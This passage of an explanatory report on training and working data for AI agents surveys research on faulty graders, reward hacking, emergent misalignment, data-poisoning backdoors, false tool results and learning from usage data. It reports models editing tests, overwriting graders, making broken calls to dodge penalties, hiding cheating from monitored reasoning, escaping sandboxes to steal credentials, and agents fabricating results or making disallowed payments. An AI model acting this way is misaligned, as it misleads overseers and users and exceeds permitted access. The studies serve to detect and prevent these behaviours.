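where p is the probability that an attempt is right and f is the false-pass rate, the share of wrong attempts that pass. The table keeps f at 2%.

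| Attempts that are right | Attempts that pass | Rewarded attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 0.2% | 2.2% | 91% |
| 2% | 4.0% | 49% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 28% |
| 20% | 21.6% | 7% |
| 50% | 51.0% | 2% |

The same grader does far more damage on hard tasks than on easy ones, and developers mostly want hard tasks. The grader also distorts the pass rates developers use to choose tasks. An impossible task would show a pass rate of 2%, about the minimum that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted.

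Real graders make different kinds of errors. Programs that check mathematical answers against a reference almost never accept wrong ones, but they reject about 7% to 14% of right ones, often because of formatting. Language models used as judges more often accept wrong work. In one test that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If only 5% of attempts were right, 88% of the attempts rewarded by a judge with those error rates would be wrong.

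Incorrect work can also pass software tests. Researchers searched for incorrect fixes that pass the tests and found one for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks and for at least 25% of R2E-Gym tasks. Prime Intellect had kept nearly all of R2E-Gym after validating it, but had not looked for such fixes.

### Why training can raise the wrong share

If false passes are random, training lowers the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong. Right attempts earn a reward every time and wrong ones only 2% of the time, so the model learns to give right answers more often. By the time half its attempts are right, that share has fallen from 28% to 2%.

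Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when this holds. They define

J = 1 − f − m

where m is the share of right attempts that the grader rejects. In their mathematical model, wrong answers become rarer if J is above zero and more common if it is below. At exactly zero, the grader gives no useful information. The grader in the example has a J of 0.98, and the judge that passed a third of wrong answers still has about 0.5. When Rad and colleagues added random errors to the grading of Python exercises, learning did reverse at around J = 0.

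The outcome changes if all 19 wrong attempts that pass use the same trick, such as stopping the program before the tests run and reporting success. The trick gets the same score as the 50 correct solutions, so RL makes both more common. If both grow in proportion until the pass rate reaches 100%, the trick goes from 1.9% of all attempts to 28%.

The agent's use of the trick will probably grow faster than that. Correct solutions differ from task to task, but one trick may work on hundreds of tasks, so rewarding it on one makes the agent more likely to use it on the others. On tasks that the agent cannot yet solve, only the trick earns rewards. Both effects push the wrong share above 28%.

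*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes training in which the grader consistently gives the wrong score to outputs with a certain property. In results that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a grader for arithmetic problems wrongly passed any answer containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when it was trained with a correct grader. When the grader instead wrongly passed answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a loophole that worked only half the time.

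Loopholes that nobody planted can have the same effect. In another experiment, a weak judge scored answers to medical questions against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

Chance also matters, because a model has to stumble on a loophole before training can reinforce it. Of 10 otherwise identical training runs against one judge of mathematical answers, 5 collapsed, mostly into producing empty answers that the judge accepted. One successful trial run is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe.

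### Finding and repairing faulty graders

The usual warning sign is a training score that keeps rising while the score from a more reliable grader stalls or falls. Developers can look for it by keeping the more reliable grader out of training. In an experiment with logic puzzles, the two scores began to diverge after about 250 training steps.

A gap between the scores does not prove that a model has learned to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that many apparent hacks were genuine attempts at the task that had bugs but passed weak tests. A person or another model has to read the trajectories to tell the difference.

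Repairing a grader can be cheap once developers know about the fault. Gupta and Joshi report several results:

- An automated process repaired 9 of 11 hackable coding tasks for $3.60.
- Stricter graders for tool-use tasks cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without changing how often agents succeeded.
- For one set of programming exercises, researchers could predict which tests were weak from 16 sample solutions per task. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false passes.

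Judges are harder to repair, because nobody can list every text that might fool them. Researchers trained one judge to reject known tricks, which prevented all eight earlier collapses. A new search then found other texts that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time. Using a trusted grader occasionally also has limits. In the arithmetic experiments, using one every tenth step made a permanent stall temporary, but preventing collapse required using one every second step.

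Better graders and environments have reduced reward hacking in commercial models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited tests instead of fixing the code. According to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), Anthropic greatly reduced such behaviour in Claude 4 through better environments, clearer rewards and monitoring.

The problem returned in new forms as agents became more capable. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites Cursor's audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro. An AI auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Monitoring also has a limit, because if developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, it can learn to cheat without mentioning it.

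### Impossible and underspecified tasks

An impossible task with a sound grader only wastes compute. With a leaky grader, every rewarded attempt is wrong. At a false-pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one pass in 64 attempts is

1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73%

so an impossible task would usually satisfy a developer who keeps any task with one success in 64. An attempt by a person is a better check.

Underspecified tasks create a similar problem. OpenAI's SWE-bench audits found many tests for requirements that were missing from the task instructions. An agent can reliably meet such requirements only if it cheats by finding and reading the hidden tests, so training on these tasks plausibly rewards looking for the tests.

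There is some indirect evidence that faulty training data can make agents less reliable. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model could overwrite its own grader. Its first attempts failed and it went back to honest work, but it later tried again and succeeded. This happened most readily when honest work earned few rewards, as it does on impossible tasks.

Graders that reject right answers do less damage, but they still affect behaviour. Correcting these rejections in one mathematics experiment raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. In another, the grader rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

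Tests that check only what the instruction lists may also fail to teach agents to anticipate needs that nobody wrote down. In Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, Ege Erdil says that tests copied from public repositories worked as graders when models still struggled to follow exact instructions, but that models can now do this and find it harder to anticipate unstated needs.

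Mechanize, which sells training tasks, gave agents 24 hours to write software that imitates a Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. The agents could compare their work with a perfect reference version. Most checked only that games started, and none played them, so their software started games well but ran badly during play. The agents stopped once their own narrow checks passed, though the test does not show that earlier training data caused this habit.

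### How reward hacking spreads

A flaw in a grader can spread from one model to the next through demonstrations. Rogero recounts a harmless case at OpenAI, where a grader meant to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality scored answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models mentioned these creatures more often, OpenAI used some of their output to train new models, and the tendency spread.

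Cheating can spread in the same way. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers trained six models on demonstrations, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the models began to hack within 100 steps of later RL, and their real performance collapsed. Selecting the demonstrations with a reliable grader removed the effect. Many developers train on trajectories from stronger models, so they have reason to check how those models succeeded as well as whether they did.

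A larger concern is that a model that learns to cheat on tasks may start to misbehave elsewhere, which researchers call emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported it in November 2025 in a study of RL on the company's own coding environments. They gave a model information about possible hacks, either in its prompt or in documents it trained on, then trained it with RL on tasks where the hacks worked. When they tested it in unrelated situations, the model was more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research.

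Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) report in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* that three remedies worked in that study. The first was to prevent the hacking. The second was safety training on a wide variety of situations. Rogero reports that training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. The third was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable. The model then learns to hack when someone permits it, rather than to ignore what people want.

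Later findings differ on how far the misconduct spreads. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most models learned to hack, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. In the runs they list, the average rate of misconduct across six tests ranged from 2.3% to 14.8%. One model averaged 12.8% mainly because it framed a colleague in 65% of cases in one test. A comparison model that had no chance to hack also drifted slightly towards misconduct.

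Yudelson and Ivanov did not tell their models about hacks in advance and trained them on a wider range of coding environments. The models still found many hacks. One replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success. The hacking carried over to some new environments, but scores on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests of wider misconduct stayed near zero. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a model trained on varied hacks may learn a set of techniques, while one trained on a few simple hacks described in advance may learn that it is a cheater. They add that their training may have been too weak.

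In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The model from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. But the hacking model behaved well in tests without a clear grader or a way to gain from misconduct, so ordinary behavioural tests could easily have missed the problem.

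The size of the effect depends on the setup. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that reported rates vary with the model, the dataset and the training method, and that some tests count lost ability as misconduct. The studies agree more closely that cheating learned on some tasks carries over to others where the model expects a score. This is enough to make an agent unreliable at work that people check with tests.

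Telling the agent not to cheat may not help much. Rogero cites a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR in which a model reward hacked in 80% of attempts at a task. Adding "Please do not reward hack" lowered the rate only to 70%, and asking the model to use the methods the task's designer intended raised the rate to 95%.

### When wrong rewards do little harm

Some models learn well from very unreliable rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems. They reversed every test result, pass or fail, in a random share of the groups of attempts. The average test score on new problems was 0.890 without reversals, within one percentage point of that with 20% of groups reversed, and 2 points lower with 30% reversed. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. The researchers work for Handshake,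 which sells training data.

The explanation is an average over many groups. Reversing a group exactly reverses the comparison among its attempts. If q is the share of reversed groups, the average signal is

(1 − 2q) × the correct signal

When 20% of groups are reversed (q = 20%), training still pushes in the right direction at 60% of its full strength. The errors average out because the experiment picked new groups to reverse each time. Errors from a faulty test do not average out if the test makes the same mistake on every pass.

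Errors in individual attempts did more harm. Randomly reversing 10% of them lowered scores by 3 to 5 points. The quality of the grader mattered even more. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model as the grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model. In other experiments, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were wrong, while a Qwen model tolerated 40%.

False passes can also be harmless when a model cannot learn them. Weak tests for one set of Python problems raised the training score by 8.4 points but left accuracy on other problems unchanged. The number of false passes did not grow over 800 steps.

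Stranger still, completely random rewards can raise test scores. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Researchers have offered several explanations:

- The model may have seen the test. Given 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it can complete the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards helped the Qwen model but did little for the Llama model or harmed it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that the training makes the model retrieve stored answers.
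- The training method may have an effect of its own. RL usually caps how far one update can move the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that, with random rewards, the capped updates mainly change how varied the model's answers are.
- The model may already have the ability. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that some random updates happen to reinforce useful behaviour that the prompt already brings out.

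All these explanations depend on something the model learned earlier. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they cannot teach an agent an unfamiliar job. The gains largely disappeared on a newer math test.

The evidence about reward errors comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics problems. None studied how faulty graders affect training on long agent tasks.

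### Corrupted and planted data

Wrong answers in a dataset usually do harm in proportion to their number. Reviewers found errors in 62% of a sample from a dataset that teaches models to query databases. In an experiment with math problems, researchers replaced correct reference answers with a model's own mistakes. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. Only rechecking the answers helped, while mathematical corrections for known error rates did not.

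A backdoor is a fault that someone plants in a model on purpose. The model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of planted documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training dataset grows. Many people had assumed that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and the additional clean text in the larger datasets gave almost no extra protection.

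The K2 Team left unverified solutions in its pretraining text, relying on correct text to dilute the errors. That reasoning applies to ordinary mistakes, because the data also contains thousands of correct examples. But planted documents can use a rare trigger that appears in almost no other text, so the data may contain nothing to counteract what the model learns from them.

Adding clean data can even make a planted fault stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a harmless behaviour, answering in German. A model trained only on the planted examples never answered in German. When the researchers added a large amount of similar clean data, it did so in 72% of tests with the trigger and in none without it. They found the same pattern in a small image classifier.

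Their explanation is that the planted examples alone do not show whether the behaviour depends on the trigger or on the type of task, because the two always occur together. Training tends to link the behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task, without the behaviour, rule out the task and leave the trigger as the only explanation.

This also affects inoculation prompting, because permission to hack can itself trigger misaligned answers. When Clarke and colleagues mixed examples of permitted hacking with ordinary ones, misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under the permissive prompt, but the rate under a normal prompt did not change.

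Developers who screen each dataset separately could therefore approve two that are harmful only in combination. A single harmful dataset can also look harmless to a reader. In the experiment with German answers, none of the planted examples contained a German word, so a screen for German text would have found nothing. Developers also need to test the finished model, but these tests can miss a backdoor if none of them includes the trigger.

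## The data agents read while they work

While working, an agent depends on records that someone else made, often for another purpose. When those records are wrong, the agent's answer may still look normal.

### One request, step by step

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sales analyst who asks which of last quarter's leads (potential customers) the company should follow up on. The agent has to find the leads in a sales database, match them with call transcripts in another database, judge each customer's intent from the transcripts, and know what the company considers a good lead. Suppose the analyst also asks the agent to book a call with each one. The table shows how faulty records could mislead the agent at each stage.

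| Stage | Fault in the records | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for leads | Duplicated: one customer appears under two names, with half its history under each | The agent ranks the customer too low or contacts it twice |
| Reading transcripts | Missing: nobody recorded the call in which the customer declined | The agent lists the customer as interested |
| Reading notes | Contradictory: the budget is $50,000 in one place and $5,000 in another | The agent picks one figure without mentioning the other |
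| Looking up the contact | Stale: the contact left in June | The invitation goes to the wrong person |
| Choosing a calendar | Ambiguous: three calendars match "the sales calendar" | The agent books the call in the wrong one |

The last step is to send the invitations, which the agent can't take back. Any of these faults can occur without an error message. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) distinguishes loud failures, where an agent reports that the data is unavailable, from silent ones, where it asserts a result it never obtained. If the agent reports the problem, people can deal with it, but otherwise they may act on the made-up result.

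### Errors over many steps

Long tasks give faulty records more chances to do damage. If each of n steps depends on a record that is right with probability r, and errors are independent, all the records are right with probability

rⁿ

If an agent reads one record at each of 20 steps and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 records are right is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% when each has a 99% chance of being right, and 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% when each has a 95% chance. For all 20 to be right in 95% of runs, each would need about a 99.7% chance.

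Independence means that one wrong record does not make another more likely. In practice, errors often cluster. Suppose a failed update leaves 5% of customers with entirely outdated records. Each record still has a 95% chance of being right, but an agent working on one customer's task reads either 20 good records or 20 bad ones, so 95% of runs are free of errors instead of 36%. Whatever the pattern of errors, the share of error-free runs is at most r and at least 1 − n(1 − r), or zero if that is negative. For 20 steps, the range is 80% to 99% when records are right 99% of the time, and 0% to 95% when they are right 95% of the time.

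Clustered errors are also harder to notice. If all of a customer's records are out of date in the same way, an agent that compares them will find no inconsistencies.

Checks can improve the result a lot. If the agent finds and corrects a share c of the wrong records, the formula becomes

(1 − (1 − r)(1 − c))ⁿ

The table gives the share of 20-step runs in which every record is right after checking.

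| Accuracy of each record | No checks | Checks correct half the errors | Checks correct 80% of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 96% |
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 82% |
| 90% | 12% | 36% | 67% |

Retrying is the simplest form of recovery, but it works only for some faults. If 5% of tool calls fail at random, one retry cuts the failure rate to 0.25%, and 95% of 20-step runs succeed. Retrying doesn't help when a record is outdated, because the agent reads the same value again.

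In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) found this difference when they planted 12 types of fault in the responses of agents' tools. For the weakest of five agents, retries raised the success rate after timeouts to 100%, from as low as 30%. With outdated data, that agent's success rate was only 30% or 40%, whatever remedy the researchers tried.

The formula can be too pessimistic because some wrong records do not affect the outcome. It also counts only errors in the records, so it can be too optimistic when the agent itself makes a mistake. For example, an agent that picks the wrong customer at step 2 may read accurate records for the next 18 steps and still get everything wrong.

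### Ambiguous names

Agents did much worse on Turing's simulated calendar tasks when the instructions used descriptions instead of exact identifiers, because a description can match several records even when each of them is correct. *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) reports a success rate of 89% with the identifier and 41% with a description. Both figures come from one scenario, in which the agent must give Alice access to Bob's project calendar.

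Bob has several calendars, with identifiers such as "bob-development" and "bob-personal". Some agents took the first match without checking it. Others repeatedly looked up the same calendar or invented an identifier.

Turing also classified 500 failed tool calls. In 51% of them, the agent chose the right tool but gave it the wrong arguments, for example by leaving out a calendar identifier. In 23%, it chose the wrong tool. Turing does not name the models it tested, and it sells environments of this kind. The result dates from February 2026, so newer agents may do better. One scenario also cannot show how often such ambiguity occurs in ordinary work.

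### Missing, outdated and contradictory documents

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of several document faults on the same task. A coding agent called the builder reads a company's documents and chats, then writes a customer-support agent. The support agent handles tickets from simulated customers, and a program checks whether each ticket ends in the right state. Every support agent used the same model, so differences in their scores came from what the builders had given them.

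For one experiment, the group prepared five versions of the documents, using the same 67 tickets and 17 company rules. The complete version stated every rule clearly. Deleting key clauses from two of the rules lowered the pass rate by a median of 15 percentage points. Splitting rules across several pages did much less harm, and adding contradictory drafts or unrelated documents did no harm.

The missing clauses did so much damage because the agents guessed. One deleted clause named the team responsible for audit log exports. Without it, the agents should have left the team field alone or passed the ticket to a person. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every one of these tickets. They sent the requests to a team that appeared only in a note marked as no longer applicable, and told the customers they had done so.

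Contradictions are probably more harmful in real companies than in this experiment. The contradictory pages had dates or labels such as "draft", and each version had at most 60 documents, so the builders could read them all. Devanathan and colleagues point out that contradictions in real company records often have no such labels. In *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), which simulates 30 projects, agents struggled both when chats, emails, reports and slides gave different versions of the same information and when someone revised a figure but left the earlier records unchanged.

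Outdated rules did more harm in a larger test by Devanathan and colleagues, which simulated an airline with more than 10,000 documents. Agents that had all the current rules they needed passed about 70% of tickets when they also had fewer than six outdated versions of those rules, and about a third when they had six or more. A few outdated versions could be harmless. On one ticket about a hotel refund, agents with three or four passed all 14 attempts.

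This comparison does not prove that the old versions caused the failures, because rules that change often may be harder to apply. The group also ran each combination of builder and design only once.

Agents also get operational data from customers, who make mistakes too. Cooperative customers got the right outcome 66% of the time. Customers who gave a wrong detail and corrected it in their next message got the right outcome less than half as often. Many agents had already changed the ticket or made a payment before the correction arrived, and did not undo it. Requiring confirmation before any irreversible step would prevent some of these errors without improving the records.

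### False results from tools

Tools can also return false information. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results that 14 models received from three tools: a web search, another model that summarised documents, and a program that ran calculations. In the search test, they replaced the right answer with an outdated or easily confused one, such as the name of a former German chancellor.

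Agents repeated the false answer in 68.0% of cases when the search returned it, in 40.1% when it came from the summarising model, and in 35.5% when it came from the calculator. Some of this trust is reasonable, since a model's memory may be out of date, which is why people give agents a search tool. But the agents also abandoned answers they gave correctly without a tool. With false search results, this happened 56.4% of the time. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after seeing altered results.

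Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, still adopted about half of the plausible false results. When the group replaced the right answer with an unrelated value, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, agents repeated that value in 12.6% of cases.

Two false results in one task lowered the success rate much more than one did. The group gave six models 54 tasks that required looking up a fact and then using it in a calculation. The models solved more than 98% of the tasks when both results were correct, but only 20% to 26% when both were altered. They adopted each false result between 49% and 63% of the time, so by the multiplication rule, about 18% to 23% of attempts should avoid both.

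The agents sometimes noticed a problem. They often made more tool calls when the results were false, and some wrote the correct value in their reasoning. But they still gave the user the false value, usually without a warning.

Instructing the agents to verify results reduced the problem for all three tools and lowered accuracy only slightly when the results were correct. Labelling a source as unreliable also helped somewhat. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* describes a different check, in which a second model compares the agent's claims with what its tools returned. This reduced fabrication, but it cannot detect a false tool result that the agent reports faithfully.

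### Messy databases

Company databases combine several of these faults. Ma and colleagues interviewed six companies in technology, finance, food services, online retail, business software and healthcare that were building agents to answer questions about their data. Four difficulties came up repeatedly: a question may require several databases, the same item may have a different identifier in each, the answer may have to be extracted from free text, and the question may depend on specialist knowledge that the data does not contain.

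The group then built a test with 104 questions about 17 datasets. Because company data is private, they took clean public data and made it messy. A book might have the identifier "bid_123" in one table and "bref_123" in another. A contract worth $1.5 million might appear as "1.5M", as "one million five hundred thousand dollars", or as the sum of two smaller amounts.

The best of three agents, which used GPT-5.5, answered 57% of the questions correctly on the first try. Given five tries, it answered 70% correctly at least once. None of the agents answered any question about patents correctly, partly because the dates appeared in forms such as "March the 18th, 2019" that their search patterns missed. Newer models have since come out, so current agents would probably score higher.

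Better documentation made little difference. In the main test, the agents received descriptions of the databases and hints about how the data was messy. Removing the hints, or both the hints and the descriptions, changed each agent's accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. The hints sometimes misled agents into fixing a problem that did not affect the question.

On a set of government contracts, however, the hints mattered more. Agents that had them examined the faulty identifiers row by row, while agents without them never discovered the fault and returned wrong answers. The agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro made 22.7 tool calls per attempt without the hints, compared with 48.9 with them, because it missed the fault.

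Another model reviewed a sample of the wrong answers and attributed about 90% of them to a bad plan or a mistake in carrying it out, and only about 11% to choosing the wrong data. But poorly organized data can also contribute to mistakes in execution. One agent made such a mistake when it searched for "MALE" in medical records and also matched "FEMALE", which a separate, consistent column for sex would have prevented.

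Four of the study's eleven authors work for Hasura PromptQL, which sells software for querying company data in ordinary language. The sponsors of the Berkeley laboratory behind the test include PromptQL, Google, Microsoft and the database company Snowflake. Public grants also supported the work.

### How often poor data stops company projects

There is much less evidence about how often bad records stop projects than about how they mislead agents. Ma and colleagues quote survey findings that 72% of organisations keep data in separate silos and 82% report that silos disrupt important work, but do not say who conducted or paid for the surveys. The figures also measure how common the problem is, not how many projects it delayed or ended.

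The six interviews are more specific, but they covered only companies already building an agent, so they cannot show how many others gave up or never started because of their data.

Some large companies have deployed agents despite having enormous amounts of data. Ma and colleagues report that thousands of OpenAI employees use an internal agent to search 70,000 datasets, and that Uber's tool for querying its data handles more than 1.2 million queries a month. This usage shows that a company need not tidy all its records before an agent becomes useful, although both companies have large engineering teams and the figures do not measure how many answers were right.

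### Records an agent cannot reach

A record that an agent can't open is as useless to it as one that doesn't exist. Some limits on access are deliberate. In Turing's simulated office, an agent can't see other people's private calendars, and some events appear only as "busy", so it can't tell whether such an event is a fixed meeting or an hour set aside for reading. Wider permissions would help the agent schedule calls but would also expose private information.

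Other knowledge exists only in people's heads. An analyst may know that a fair comparison of share prices has to account for splits and dividends, but an agent can't learn this from the price table. In the test by Ma and colleagues, 62% of the questions required specialist knowledge of this kind.

Websites can also block agents, which stops them in the middle of a job, whereas crawler bans mainly limit the text available for training. The leading legal dispute concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity whose assistant can shop on Amazon for a user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not authorise this. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against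 hacking, and a similar California law.

A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, overturned it on August 4, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief against Amazon's position, explains that the judges reasoned that the user accesses Amazon with the help of Perplexity's tool. Retail Insight Network reports that the court limited its ruling to the facts before it and set no general rule for agents.

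Amazon asked the appeals court to intervene again and lost on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case has returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

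The appeals ruling does not stop Amazon from using technical blocks. On September 20, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well.

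An agent blocked from the largest shop may recommend a worse or more expensive product without detecting the mistake. Developers can negotiate access, and Amazon compares the arrangement it wants to the one between food delivery apps and restaurants. Under such an arrangement, access would depend on commercial agreements as much as on an agent's ability.

### Whether agents can clean the data themselves

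Much of this problem may be temporary, because stronger agents could clean and document records themselves. The airline test by Devanathan and colleagues gives this idea some support. Each builder made six versions of the airline's support agent. For some, it compiled the 10,000 documents into short, linked notes, and for the others it left them unchanged. Support agents that worked from notes cost less than half as much per ticket. After about 80 tickets, the savings covered the extra cost of preparing and updating the notes.

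Agents with notes also handled rule changes better. Agents that searched the original documents did 11 to 13 percentage points worse on rules the airline had revised than on new rules. For agents with notes or other compiled versions, the gap was 3 to 7 points, because the builder had usually replaced the old rule.

But cleaning can introduce errors. In another part of the test, the builder based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 filtered documents by date and missed newly added files, and its support agent's score dropped sharply. A DeepSeek model treated internal chats as distractions. Updates rarely fixed a poor first set of notes, so a company that lets an agent reorganise its records should test the result before relying on it.

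Many failures would remain even with better data. When the support agents had every rule they needed and fewer than six outdated versions, they still failed about three in ten airline tickets. When ineligible customers politely asked for an exception, about nine in ten agents made payments that the rules did not allow, often with the relevant rule in their notes. Stronger models could plausibly reduce these failures, along with errors from duplicates, odd formats and clearly marked drafts.

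Cleaning data can't recover a fact that nobody wrote down. In the case of the missing rule about audit logs, a better agent could notice the gap, ask an employee which team was responsible, and save the answer for later tickets. This works only if the employee knows the answer and has time to give it.

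## Learning from agents' own use

Developers can also use usage data to help train an agent's next version, if they are allowed to keep it. Usage data consists of the logs, corrections and outcomes that people produce when they use a deployed system. Unlike bought or generated tasks, it comes from real requests by people who need the result.

### From a keystroke to a reward

Developers can turn usage data into tasks. For example, they can save a project as it stood when a user asked for a change, then write tests based on the version the user finally kept. Barber and Denain mention that Cursor can build tasks from its users' data. Developers can also turn users' reactions directly into rewards, and Cursor has published how it does this.

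Its simplest case is Tab, a feature of its code editor that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. As Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an accepted suggestion could earn a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

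0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when p is lower. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion.

Each training step changes the parameters θ in the direction

average of r × ∇ log π_θ(a | s)

where s is the state of the code, a is the model's action, r is the reward, and ∇ log π_θ(a | s) is the change in θ that would make the action more probable. The formula holds only for actions that the current model took. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can collect data for the next step, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

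The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, they accepted about as many suggestions as before. Nearly all of the gain in acceptance rate could have come from dropping unwanted suggestions instead of writing better ones.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its agent model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for new faults and releases it. In a trial that gave different users different versions, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor values training on real interactions mainly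 because the person using a computer is much harder to simulate than the computer itself.

### What users' reactions leave out

Most reactions have more than one possible explanation.

| Reaction | Likely meaning | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts an edit | The edit is right | The user did not read it closely |
| The edit is still there a week later | The edit works | Nobody has run that part of the program |
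| The user sends a correction | The agent made a mistake | The request left something out |
| The user leaves early | The agent failed | The agent had already finished the job |

Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the scoring. Cursor initially discarded any attempt that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer made broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded attempt could not receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Composer then began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it did not write. Although Tab is often right to show nothing, an agent that keeps asking questions does no work. Cursor noticed the drop in edits and changed the reward.

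Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to hide in real use, because users complain when they don't get what they need. But users can only complain about failures they notice. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested often passed on false search results without a warning, and a user who believed the answer would probably have been satisfied.

Users may also reward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it too agreeable. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

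Some outcomes arrive too late for a five-hour cycle. Composer's users currently react within about an hour of an edit. Cursor expects agents to work for several hours between reactions. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result. Neither kind of feedback would reveal an accounting error that surfaces in next year's audit.

Usage logs also overrepresent the tasks an agent already does well, because people stop giving it tasks it fails at. Tab's model, for example, gets no reaction when it shows nothing, so it has little chance to learn that a suggestion it withheld was good. Some randomness in its choices helps, but users then see more bad suggestions.

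### Why large providers have an advantage

Single reactions are so noisy that learning from them takes many users. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of Tab is better than one whose suggestions users accept 25% of the time. If each version shows n suggestions, the standard error of the difference between their acceptance rates is about

√(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / n)

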